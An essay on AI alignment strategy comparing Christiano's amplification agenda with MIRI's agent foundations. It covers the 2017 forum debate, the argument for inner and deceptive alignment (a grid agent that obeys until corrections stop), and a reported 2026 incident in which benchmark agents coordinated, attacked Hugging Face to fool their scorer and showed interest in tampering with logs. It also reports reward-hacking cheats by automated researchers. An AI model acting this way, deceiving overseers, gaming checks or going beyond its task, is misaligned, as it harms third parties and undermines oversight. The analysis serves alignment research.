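# Christiano's alignment research and MIRI's agent foundations: substitutes or complements?

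## The 2017 exchange that raised the question

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that tries to do what its operators want. By 2017, the researchers working on it disagreed about where to begin. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who finished a doctorate in learning theory that year, wanted to find safe versions of the methods that were already producing powerful AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was best known for theoretical work on how an agent would ideally reason and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI called this work agent foundations.

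Two efforts are substitutes if success in one lowers the value of the other, and complements if it raises it. Anyone deciding where to donate or work has reason to care which is true of Christiano's research and MIRI's. In July 2017 a commenter on an online forum asked Christiano about this. In what he called a caricature, he answered that MIRI's implicit view was that "learning will lead to doom", and that he and MIRI were both looking for a way round that danger, but by quite different routes.

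Christiano knew MIRI's work well. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented at length on both programmes, pointed out that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety research, had Christiano as one of four technical advisers when it investigated a grant to MIRI. Another commenter, whom Dai quotes, recalled that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and gradually moved towards machine learning. He went from his doctorate to alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes his aim as letting people build AI assistants, however powerful, that can compete with unaligned ones and only try to help their operators.

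Jessica Taylor, whose post started the exchange, came from MIRI's side. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), written for MIRI, surveyed eight research areas on how to keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems become more intelligent and autonomous. Taylor had left MIRI's staff by the time she wrote about Christiano's agenda, as she noted at the top of the post.

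### Learning, search and logic

The exchange depends on a division of AI into ingredients. One is learning, which means getting an AI's behaviour by adjusting a model until it scores well on data or reward, instead of writing the reasoning by hand. A parcel company might train a model on traffic records until it predicts how long each road takes at each hour. Nobody writes the rules that lead from the hour and the weather to a driving time, and usually nobody can find them by inspecting the model afterwards.

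Search means going through possible actions and keeping the one that scores best on some measure. The company's route planner compares thousands of orders in which a van could make its stops and keeps the quickest. Logic means deriving what must be true from what is already given. If a driver may work at most nine hours and the day's stops take at least ten, the program can deduce that the round needs a second driver without trying any routes.

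Working systems combine these ingredients, and the combination can be less safe than its parts. Suppose the learned model wrongly predicts that a closed tunnel takes four seconds to cross. If the model is only used for forecasts, this is a small error, since it is right about every other road. But a route planner that relies on the model will send every van to the tunnel, because its search picks whatever looks quickest. So a researcher who wants a safe system has to examine both the individual ingredients and how they behave together.

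### What Taylor objected to

Taylor (2017), in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, treats alignment research as a kind of strategy and accordingly uses "alignment" broadly, to mean using a system of humans and computers to do a good thing. She begins with her own caricature, in which powerful actors first gain influence and later use it to get what they want. If the well-meaning actors can copy whatever methods the others use to gain influence, while keeping their own purposes, most of the influence will end up in good hands. For AI, this means taking a proposed system that would do harm and building an equally powerful one that does good. Taylor likes the ambition of this approach, writing that Christiano's agenda "goes for the throat" and yields an actual strategy, whereas agent foundations yields a list of research questions about strategy.

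Taylor's criticisms concern ALBA, Christiano's 2016 proposal, which alternates between letting many copies of an agent work together on parts of a task and training a fast model to reproduce what the group does. She objected to its scope, arguing that it could match only rivals whose power comes from learning. Learning needs feedback, which is available for recognising objects in pictures but not, or not enough, for philosophy. A person can mark a philosophical answer right or wrong, but only by using some way of judging that did not itself come from being marked. In Taylor's view, agents reason as well as learn, so a method that copies only the learned part of a rival's ability will not reproduce the rest.

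She gave three ways in which people might develop a powerful AI without being able to explain its power as learning. They might organise it very much like a human brain and expect it to behave like one. They might produce it by natural selection inside a single large simulated world. Or they might understand reasoning well enough to build a system that reasons according to that understanding, which is close to what MIRI hoped for. She argued that ALBA could not produce an aligned equivalent in any of these cases.

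Taylor also thought that ALBA resists formal analysis. To show that a group of cooperating copies is more capable than one copy, a theorist needs a model of a human as an agent with limited computing power, and no available model was adequate. The same gap affects two other parts of the scheme: the overseer, who must know enough about what an AI did to judge it, and the "red team" that looks for situations in which the AI misbehaves. She added that a formal account of power would need decision theory and logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but take too much computation to derive), both of which were on MIRI's agenda. Her criticism therefore implied that MIRI's results might help Christiano by supplying the theory needed to check his proposal.

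Taylor thought a further mismatch was at the root of the difficulty. The argument that cooperating copies get more done makes sense for agents that deliberate, as humans do when they think a problem through, but the systems that ALBA aligns are learners.

Her remaining complaint was that ALBA relied on claims that were merely plausible, namely that cooperation among copies would raise capability, that oversight would work, and that red teams would find the failures. She thought that someone who finds a claim plausible usually has no detailed model in which it is true, and without such a model there is nothing to build a proof from. She made an exception for puzzles and parts of mathematics, where a researcher can simply search for a proof or a refutation, but alignment did not seem to her like such a field. She concluded that ALBA had improved her understanding a good deal, but that she did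 not know how to take it much further.

### Christiano's reasons for starting with learning

In a reply to Taylor's post, Christiano said he mostly agreed with her description of his position. He accepted that AI has drivers other than learning, but gave three reasons for starting with learning. First, it was the dominant component of powerful AI, which made it more urgent and easier to study. Second, it posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. Third, it seemed to be the hard part of the alternatives too. When he tried to analyse evolution, the tuning of a brain-inspired design, or reasoning, he got stuck on learning.

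This last reason is the most important because it addresses each of Taylor's three examples. Taylor had offered brains, evolution and explicit reasoning as sources of power that ALBA cannot draw on. Christiano replied that each of them contains learning, and that the learning makes them hard to align. If he is right, solving the problem for learning solves most of it for everything else. But he was reporting his experience of trying the alternatives, and gave no argument that it must be so. A researcher who had approached them differently might have found a different obstacle.

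He was also more hopeful about theory than Taylor was. He thought all the contested parts of ALBA could be analysed with abstractions such as optimisation power, without modelling humans as limited reasoners. For the claim that cooperating copies gain capability, he was aiming for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence. He did not expect a formal proof.

Christiano moved towards MIRI on one point, agreeing that nobody could be confident in any alignment scheme without a better understanding of deliberation. But he wanted to find out exactly what one needs to know about it, "a more surgical approach than most MIRI folk" took, because he thought they wanted an expansive understanding of good reasoning.

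A commenter, apparently Dai, doubted that so little would be enough. He saw two ways to become confident that an AI deliberates well. One is to understand what ideal reasoning is, philosophically, mathematically and as an algorithm, and then show that the AI approximates it. The other is to define ideal reasoning as whatever a group of people would conclude in a safe and supportive setting, and show that the AI reaches much the same conclusions. He thought the first was impossible for a system containing a machine-learned imitation of a human, because nobody understands what is inside the imitation. He also did not see what evidence anyone could gather in time to show the second.

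Christiano rejected the choice. He wrote that an aligned AI has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect on their values, but it need not arrive at the values they would hold after long reflection. He argued that if he watched a less capable engineer build a toaster and then tested it, he would be right to use it even without a theory of how toasters are designed. The commenter answered that people have long experience with toasters and none with AI of this kind. He added that a subtle mistake in a textbook does little harm today because no one nearby can exploit it, but that this would change in a world with other superintelligent AIs.

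Neither of them settled this. If the commenter is right, something like MIRI's theory of reasoning would be needed before anyone could trust what Christiano wanted to build.

### The question and the caricature

The question about MIRI came in the same thread, on 18 July 2017. The questioner, again apparently Dai, opened by complaining that at least four people he knew had unpublished objections to Christiano's approach. Dai raised the same worry in another discussion that month, arguing that it was too early to call Christiano's approach more promising than MIRI's when so few people had criticised it in public.

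The questioner was puzzled because Christiano seemed to hold two conflicting views. He appeared to be designing an entire aligned AI out of learning, which would make his work an alternative to MIRI's. But he had also written that researchers should do for the other components of AI what he was doing for learning, and that he understood agent foundations as "(mostly) addressing the alignment of these other elements". In that case, he and MIRI were working on different components of the same system.

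A recent assessment by Daniel Dewey added to the questioner's confusion. Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project and had assessed the core of agent foundations for it in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He judged that if an approach like Christiano's succeeded, MIRI's would have little to add. The questioner asked why Christiano, if he saw the programmes as complements, had not corrected Dewey.

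The questioner had worked out part of an answer himself. As he understood it, Christiano was trying to build an aligned AI from learning alone because that is easier than building a realistic one, and because it might teach him how to build the realistic one later. This puzzled him more, because if MIRI was doing the same exercise with other components, the two efforts ought to fit together.

Christiano replied that learning has to be "benign / corrigible / something like that" (a corrigible AI is one that lets its operators correct it) whether it is the whole AI or one part of a larger design, so the work is needed in either case. He thought it was certainly possible to build an entire AI from learning alone, whether by evolution or by trial and reward. He wrote that this was the single most likely way for advanced AI to arrive, though not a particularly likely one. Otherwise, the design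 would include whatever useful techniques other researchers found. He considered search straightforward to add to ALBA, given a way to make the combined system harder to manipulate than its members, which ALBA needed anyway. He was vaguer about logic, and could not say what a useful technique would look like beyond letting the agent run for a while.

Christiano hoped "to have safe and safely composable versions of each important AI ingredient". He caricatured MIRI's implicit view as the belief that learning leads to doom, so the field must develop an approach that isn't doomed. He therefore counted MIRI's work as a substitute, since MIRI was "also trying to route around the apparent doomedness of learning", though by other means.

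By writing "also", Christiano included himself among those who think that learning, done in the ordinary way, looks likely to end badly. He disagreed with MIRI about the remedy, because he wanted to repair learning and, by his account, MIRI wanted to replace it.

The questioner paraphrased Christiano's view as being that once researchers have aligned learning, adding the other components does not look as hard. On this reading, MIRI's work might help with those components, but Christiano does not expect them to be very difficult anyway, "so it perhaps has more value as a substitute than a complement". The questioner asked whether this was about right. He also asked for a post explaining how to add search to ALBA, since he had not seen the straightforward way to do it and Taylor seemed not to have either. The thread ends without Christiano confirming or rejecting the paraphrase.

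### Two senses of "substitute"

Christiano's two statements are compatible. He was describing what MIRI's results would be about when he said that it addresses the other elements, and what MIRI hoped to achieve with those results when he called it a substitute. A theory of sound logical reasoning could make the logical part of a mixed AI safe, and it could also let someone build an AI that barely uses learning.

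These two uses differ in how much MIRI's progress helps when Christiano does well. Let *p* be the chance that Christiano's programme succeeds and *q* the chance that MIRI's does, and assume for simplicity that the two are independent. If either success is enough to avoid catastrophe, the chance of a good outcome is *p* + *q* − *pq*. When *p* is 80%, raising *q* by ten percentage points adds only two points, since in most cases Christiano would have succeeded anyway. If a safe AI needs both, the chance is *pq*, and the same improvement adds eight points. When *p* is 20%, the improvement adds eight points if either success is enough and two if both are needed.

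The questioner's paraphrase also assumes that even if a safe AI needs safe search and safe logic, these are easy to get once learning is safe. In that case, efforts to make search and logic safe are likely to succeed with or without MIRI, so MIRI can add little as a complement. Its remaining value is as insurance in case learning cannot be made safe. The ranking of "substitute" over "complement" therefore follows from Christiano's claim that learning is the hard part. Someone who agrees with Taylor that important kinds of reasoning are not fundamentally learning has no reason to accept that ranking.

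The caricature leaves out part of MIRI's work. The year before, Taylor and colleagues had published an agenda on aligning learning systems under MIRI's name, so the institute had not given up on learning. The caricature fits agent foundations, which the questioner had asked about, better than it fits MIRI as a whole.

Christiano did not treat the view he was caricaturing as absurd, either. In a comment thread under another post on his proposal, *ALBA*, he wrote that if every machine-learning system were bound to fail catastrophically in some new situation, whatever reward its designers chose, "the remedy is to make less use of learning". He left open whether this was the case. If it was, he and MIRI would have agreed about what to do.

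## Why machine learning was expected to produce misaligned AI

In January 2017, Taylor described a disagreement between Christiano and MIRI's researchers. Christiano favoured aligning "messy" AI, while MIRI favoured developing AI on principles that people understand. By messy AI, Taylor meant systems produced by brute-force search or gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network. Gradient descent adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, in many small steps that each improve the score a little.

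Taylor also listed the beliefs she thought both sides held. An AI can be highly intelligent and still have a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A highly capable agent will tend to gather resources and deceive its operators, because doing so helps with almost any goal. The highest-scoring way to meet a reasonable-sounding objective is usually strange and bad for people, and patching one such failure tends to lead to another.

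These beliefs explain why an AI with the wrong goal would be dangerous, but not why training would give it the wrong goal, especially if its designers chose a good training objective. That requires a further argument about how training works.

### How training can reward the wrong goal

Training keeps changes to a model that improve its score. The score depends on what the model does, not on why it does it. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation that comes up in training, they earn the same score, so training does not select for one over the other.

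Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) stated this argument formally in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. MIRI supported their research and they thanked Christiano for his comments, so their account is a fair guide to the danger that both programmes had in mind. In their simplest example, an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" work equally well as goals in these mazes. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the door, or it may skilfully navigate to a red object. In the second case, its abilities have carried over to the new maze but the intended goal has not.

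The argument applies to models that have goals in a fairly strong sense. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by some objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it is not an optimiser, and many neural networks may not be optimisers either. But when training does produce one, there are two objectives to keep track of. The designers use the first, *B*, to score the model. The model uses the second, *M*, to choose what to do. Writing θ for the weights and π for a policy (a rule for acting in each situation), the relation between them is:

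θ* = argmax over θ of E[*B*(π(θ))], where π(θ) = argmax over π of E[*M*(π, θ)]

Training picks the weights whose policy does best on average by the designers' objective, *B*, while the model picks the policy that does best by its own objective, *M*. Training affects *M* only indirectly, through the behaviour that *M* produces on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making *M* agree with *B* inner alignment. They distinguish it from outer alignment, the task of choosing a *B* that captures what the designers want. A model that pursues something other than what training rewarded is inner misaligned.

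Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons to expect machine learning to produce misaligned AI. One is that only a single objective is the intended one, while a great many others may fit the same data. The number of wrong objectives does not settle how likely training is to produce one, because training favours some kinds of model, simple ones in particular. But they expected that in most cases several of the wrong objectives would be simpler than the right one.

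Another reason is that a stand-in for the real objective can take less computation to pursue. Suppose a child cared only about passing on its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, it would have to work out that an injury now slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later. An aversion to pain gets the same result with far less thought. Similarly, a cleaning robot might come to value the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. This produces clean floors in training, but the robot will scatter the dust and sweep it up again if it later gets the chance.

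If these were the only failures, designers could watch for them and retrain the model. Hubinger and colleagues were more worried about a model that understands it is in training, which they illustrated with an agent on a small grid. The designers want the agent to reach corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B. The agent runs five times, and the designers correct it if it goes to B in either of the first two runs, but not after that. If it goes to B in the first run, the correction makes it seek A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that understands all this will therefore do what the designers want until the corrections stop.

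Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment and treated it as hypothetical. It requires a model that has a goal extending beyond the next correction, knows what its trainers are selecting for, and expects the threat of correction to end. The grid example assumes all three conditions, so it shows that deception could help a model achieve its goal, but not how often training would produce a deceptive model. Further training might not help much. Once a model acts entirely as its trainers wish, its own goal makes little difference to its behaviour, so training has little effect on that goal.

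The account of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe came from Christiano himself. In his scenario, people come to rely on many automated systems to manage a world too complicated for them to understand. They can recover from early failures, but eventually a large number of systems fail together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, and people cannot regain control.

### Yudkowsky's analogy with evolution

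Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had long argued for a similar conclusion from the example of human evolution. Natural selection resembles a training process whose score is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of an organism's genes reach later generations. It optimised our ancestors for this score so hard that it produced general intelligence. Yet humans don't explicitly aim to maximise fitness. They have hundreds of other goals, such as food, friendship and sex, which led to fitness in the environment where they evolved. When circumstances changed, many people used their intelligence to have fewer children. Yudkowsky expected much the same result from any method resembling current AI that produces general intelligence.

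In 2018 he made a related claim. He argued that training a component to minimise some measure of error produces something that mostly minimises it, but with "weird squiggles" around inputs that look ordinary. His evidence was adversarial examples, inputs such as slightly altered photographs that a person finds unremarkable and a network badly misclassifies. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove these errors.

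Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to produce for itself the inputs that cause odd errors, even if it would otherwise seldom meet them, because any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one. The route planner that sends every van to a closed tunnel fails in this way. So even a model with roughly the right goal and only a few odd errors could do something terrible when a strong search process relies on it.

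In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that did some vital piece of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He claimed that existing methods would fail to meet even this standard, though by alignment he did not mean provable safety or an exact match with human values.

The analogy with evolution shows that a process can select hard for one thing and produce a mind that wants other things. Hubinger and colleagues used it to make this point but warned that it would not survive intense scrutiny. One difference they noted is that evolution selects DNA, which then builds a brain, whereas gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. Another is that early humans could not have learned about genes from anything they saw or heard. To care about their genes, they would have needed an inborn idea of what genes are.

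A language model, by contrast, can read many descriptions of what its designers want, which makes the intended goal easier for it to represent. But it can also learn from the same text what its trainers are selecting for, which is one of the conditions for deceptive alignment.

### Christiano's replies

In a 2018 online discussion, Christiano accepted that the evolution analogy shows the problem exists, but doubted that it reveals much about how hard the problem is.

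He first pointed out that evolution made no attempt to produce a creature whose goals would hold up in new situations, so it resembles a team that uses existing machine learning and makes no effort to prevent catastrophic failures. Even in 2018, he wrote, people training an AI to care about something would do better. They would include situations in which the intended goal and alternative goals call for different actions, and situations in which the AI seems to be unobserved. They would also try to find out what the AI was thinking and use this to design harder tests. A commenter explaining MIRI's views agreed that this weakened the analogy. He added that everyone working on safety at MIRI and OpenAI believed some amount of engineering would be enough, but that they disagreed about how much and what kind.

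Such tests can single out the intended goal only if each rival that is easier for training to reach differs from it in at least one training situation. Hubinger and colleagues observed that this becomes exponentially harder as the intended goal becomes more complex. If simpler goals are easier to reach, a goal that takes 30 bits to write down could have about a billion simpler rivals. But one good test can eliminate many rivals at once, and if every test halved the number that remained, 30 tests would be enough. Unlike evolution, designers who know which confusions are likely can choose such tests.

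Christiano's reply is weaker against a model that can recognise a test. Taylor's account includes a result from statistics that had shaped Christiano's thinking. A theorist can often prove that a model will keep doing well if later cases come from the same source as the training cases. That guarantee is lost if something can reliably tell the later cases from the training cases, because models that behave identically in training may do anything afterwards. Christiano's reply is therefore strong against goals like "go to something red", which a blue door exposes. Against a deceptive model, it works only if the designers can build tests that the model cannot recognise, or can learn something from the model's internals that they could not learn from its behaviour.

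Christiano also argued that evolution had no intelligent overseer, whereas people could guide an AI's training with another AI that is nearly as capable. Before anyone has an extremely intelligent AI, they will have, or could choose to train, a slightly less intelligent one. He thought MIRI's researchers kept assuming a huge gap between the overseer and the trainee. Such a gap seemed unreasonable to him even if his own method for making overseers smarter than their trainees failed.

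Yudkowsky objected to how the chain of overseers begins. He thought a person of average intelligence could not build a much smarter person with the right values, even given a thousand years. The first AI overseer would therefore have to be very smart already, and people would have to align it using gradient descent and human-labelled data, which was the original problem. Unlike gradient descent, an AI with slightly wrong goals has aims of its own, and its flaws could affect every system it helps to train. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could get a complicated scheme of AIs training AIs to work in the six months or so that he understood Christiano's plan to allow.

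Christiano's point about the overseer undermines the analogy, because humans' lead over the AI systems of a given year is much smaller than a superintelligence's lead over humans would be. But it reduces the problem to a series of smaller ones, and someone still has to solve the first and make sure that errors don't build up along the way. Hubinger and colleagues raised a similar worry about training methods that look inside a model for signs of a wrong goal. The inspector has to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them, and an inspector produced by another learning process may have the same fault.

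His remaining reply was that training an AI to accept correction is more like breeding an animal for docility than breeding it to care about one precise and complicated goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that humans could already breed a race of docile superhumans using quite basic methods. The argument from counting goals partly supports him, because a simpler target has fewer alternatives that are even simpler.

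Yudkowsky agreed that willingness to accept correction is probably simpler than the whole of human values, but thought it would be very hard to produce by training. He compared it with believing that 51, which is 3 times 17, is a prime number. A superintelligence could conceivably hold this one false belief and reason well about everything else, but it would need a very peculiar structure to do so, because almost any improvement in its arithmetic would tend to fix the belief. Similarly, he thought, an agent that became better at seeing what its own goals implied would find more and more reasons not to accept correction.

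People bred docile dogs and sheep long before anyone understood genetics, which supports Christiano's view that docility is an easy target. But the breeders were more intelligent than the animals and could see when one was not docile. Nobody has bred an animal more intelligent than its breeder. Such an animal might have learned that docile animals get to reproduce and pretended to be docile, so animal breeding does not settle whether Christiano is right.

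Christiano had a separate answer to the claim about squiggles. If the world changes and a model starts to make mistakes, its operators can retrain it on the new cases. He worried only about mistakes that nobody can recover from, such as a model dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. To prevent these, he needed a model to stay a long way from anything irreversible, which doesn't require matching a complicated boundary exactly. He hoped that leaving this wide margin would not be much harder than doing the task itself.

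Another participant doubted that caution could be separated from the rest of the work in this way. If people use an AI for something as large as preventing nuclear war, many small decisions that are all wrong in the same direction could lead to a catastrophe, even if none of them looks irreversible. This is a serious objection to relying on a wide margin for the most ambitious uses of AI. It is weaker where people can keep each task small and check the results before continuing.

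In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano made some of these disagreements easier to test. He said researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became dangerous, and measure whether their remedies worked. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated, instead of doing what the designers intended. If deceptive alignment turned out to be a real problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it the same way. Alfour expected the remedies to fail once AI systems left the laboratory and began to use outside tools, keep notes and interact with a complicated environment.

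### Why language models complicate the argument

The 2018 discussion took place before chatbots were widely used, and their training does not quite fit the evolution analogy. Developers first train a large language model to predict human text, and only then train it by reward. This order is central to *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why alignment is hard, which argues that today's models seem kind mostly because they imitate people, and that when people write kindly they are usually not plotting a betrayal.

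The essay illustrates the point with invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the correct answer with a probability of one in 10⁵⁰. After learning to predict text, it might succeed one time in a thousand, and after training by reward, 30% of the time. Almost all of the improvement comes from imitation, and the rewards mainly select among patterns the model has already learned. On this view, a model's good behavior in conversation is some evidence that it is not secretly scheming.

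The essay predicts that this protection will weaken. When developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks that a computer can check, such as passing a set of software tests, they select for success by any means, so a model that lies or cheats when this works will do better than one that does not. The more of a model's ability comes from this kind of training, the closer it gets to the situation Yudkowsky described. The essay also predicts that a future kind of AI will work more like a human brain, learn nothing by direct imitation, and be even more dangerous.

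The essay supports the prediction mainly with a general argument and reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones did. The mechanism it proposes is therefore plausible but still needs to be measured. It explains why a few years of mostly well-behaved chatbots did not refute the older argument. The author is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and names the evolution analogy as one of their disagreements.

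### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a particular program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended.

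METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

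They were mainly trying to get a passing score. Agents given impossible tasks wanted a general way to fool the automated scorer, and they hoped that Hugging Face's systems held clues about how it worked. METR found that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would be useful to the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

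This resembles the maze with the blue door. When a task is possible and the scorer is sound, an agent that wants to do the task as intended behaves much like one that wants to pass. They behave differently when the task is impossible, because the first would report that it could not finish. These agents attacked another company to try to pass. The incident is good evidence that learning can produce highly capable agents that pursue something other than what their operators want, and that they will continue even when they know it is wrong.

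It is weaker evidence of inner misalignment. If training rewarded passing scores however the agents achieved them, the agents may have learned exactly what it rewarded, in which case the fault lay in the reward. Some agents did risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. But many of these agents were close to the end of their budget or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how the behaviour arose in training, which METR did not investigate.

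The agents also did not behave like the patient deceiver in the grid example. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts it examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In the cases METR saw, they gave the automated scorer as their reason, never a wish to deceive people. They also discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, where investigators could read them. METR cautioned that there was so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that it might have missed more sophisticated tampering.

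The numbers are hard to turn into a rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so those on the message board were a small minority. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. An agent's behavior seems to have depended heavily on whether it found the others, which tests on single agents could easily have missed.

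This case gives some support to both sides of the 2022 discussion. Christiano expected to see failed attempts at serious misbehaviour while they were still survivable, and Alfour expected AI systems to wait until they were strong enough to succeed. These agents did not wait, and investigators could study what happened. But Alfour had also argued that AI systems would change in unforeseen ways when they could store information in their surroundings and work together. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

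### Repairing known failures

The other half of the pessimistic view is that people cannot repair what learning gets wrong. A month after the attack, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) addressed this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asking whether AI agents could find training methods that make other models behave better. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour for which tests already exist, including deception, reward hacking, seeking power, and agreeing with a user's false beliefs.

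For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method and use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could build on one another's results. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and the evaluation excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

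Chen and colleagues measured a method's progress as the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. Going from 60% to 70% on a test, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. For each failure, they combined the results of its tests using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if any one test showed no improvement.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's behaviour on a further test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and appeared in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour in multi-turn conversations with a model. But when the agents worked on only one test at a time, the improvement did not generalise. This fits Christiano's first reply to the evolution analogy. A varied set of tests rules out more ways of scoring well without behaving well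 than a single test does.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The proposals covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the finding suggests that the search for a remedy can be quick and cheap once a failure has good tests (an agent cost about $4 an hour to run).

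The methods only partly reduced the failures. On the tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, the full system closed 23% of the gap in one run and 29% in another, so most of the measured problem remained. Remedies could also interfere with one another, much as Taylor's list of shared beliefs predicted. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on all ten failures at once, they had to reject methods that reduced one failure and made another significantly worse.

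One of their experiments comes close to Christiano's proposal of an overseer nearly as capable as the trainee. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet could write training examples but could not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on the Petri audit to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released.

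This is encouraging for Christiano's approach, because a somewhat weaker AI did most of the measurable work of aligning a stronger one. But Sonnet was improving the same audit score that Chen and colleagues reported, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. People had already decided what counted as bad behaviour and how to detect it. Yudkowsky's objection about where the chain of overseers begins still applies to whatever the audit cannot detect.

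Chen and colleagues flagged 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods that their automated researchers proposed as involving cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might have succeeded.

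A remedy may also hide a problem instead of removing it. In "emergent misalignment", training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly much more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this behind contextual triggers, so that the model appears fixed until a trigger sets off the old behaviour. Chen and colleagues' hidden test and audits make this less likely for their methods but cannot exclude it, because a trigger may be absent from every test.

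These results count against the strongest form of the claim that nobody can repair what learning gets wrong. People can reduce many known failures considerably, and AI can help them do it. But the pessimists' argument was always mainly about failures that do not show up in testing, and an experiment on failures with good tests provides little evidence about those. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that *Foom & Doom 2* predicts will make models more treacherous.

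## Christiano's approach: making learning safe step by step

Christiano wanted a training process that produces an aligned AI, so that people would not rely on finding and fixing each failure afterwards. In slides for a January 2017 talk, Christiano (2017) applied this aim to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, and identified producing the reward as the key challenge. People can reward good work only if they can tell it from bad work, which gets harder as AI takes on tasks that nobody can do or judge unaided.

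ALBA was his proposed solution. A person who cannot judge a piece of work alone may be able to judge it with help from many copies of a weaker AI she already trusts. If so, she can train a stronger AI with their help, then use copies of that AI to train the next.

### The algorithm

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. A planner could train an AI to imitate her own judgement, but her judgement might be poor. She could instead train it on how well past designs turned out, but each new result takes ten years to arrive.

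ALBA starts with the planner, H, and a weak agent, A₀. H rates A₀'s actions as they happen, and A₀ learns to choose actions that she would immediately rate highly. A₀ doesn't try to maximise its future ratings, so it is only as far-sighted as the ratings H gives, and its main advantage over her is speed.

The next step is amplification. H splits the comparison into smaller questions, such as what each design would cost and which neighbourhoods it would serve badly. She gives each question to a copy of A₀ and combines the answers, deciding for herself how much disruption during construction a shorter journey is worth. This group is slower than a single copy but should reach a better answer. Distillation then trains a new agent, A₁, to do quickly what the group did slowly. H goes on to work with copies of A₁, and the process repeats:

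Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

The copies do not have to work together efficiently. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that even if ten copies together did only 10% better than one, the next agent could still learn from them. If all goes well, the final agent approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. With ten copies in each round, six rounds would correspond to a team of about a million, but the result is a single model that need not solve problems by dividing them up.

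### What each round has to preserve

The case for safety resembles a proof by induction. A₀ has to be aligned, and each round has to turn an aligned agent into a stronger aligned agent. Amplification can fail to preserve alignment if agents that each mean well do something harmful together. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of a group trying to raise YouTube's revenue. Some agents decide to aim for more views, and others, who don't know what the views are for, count every view three times. Distillation can also fail to preserve alignment, because the new agent may learn something other than what the group intended.

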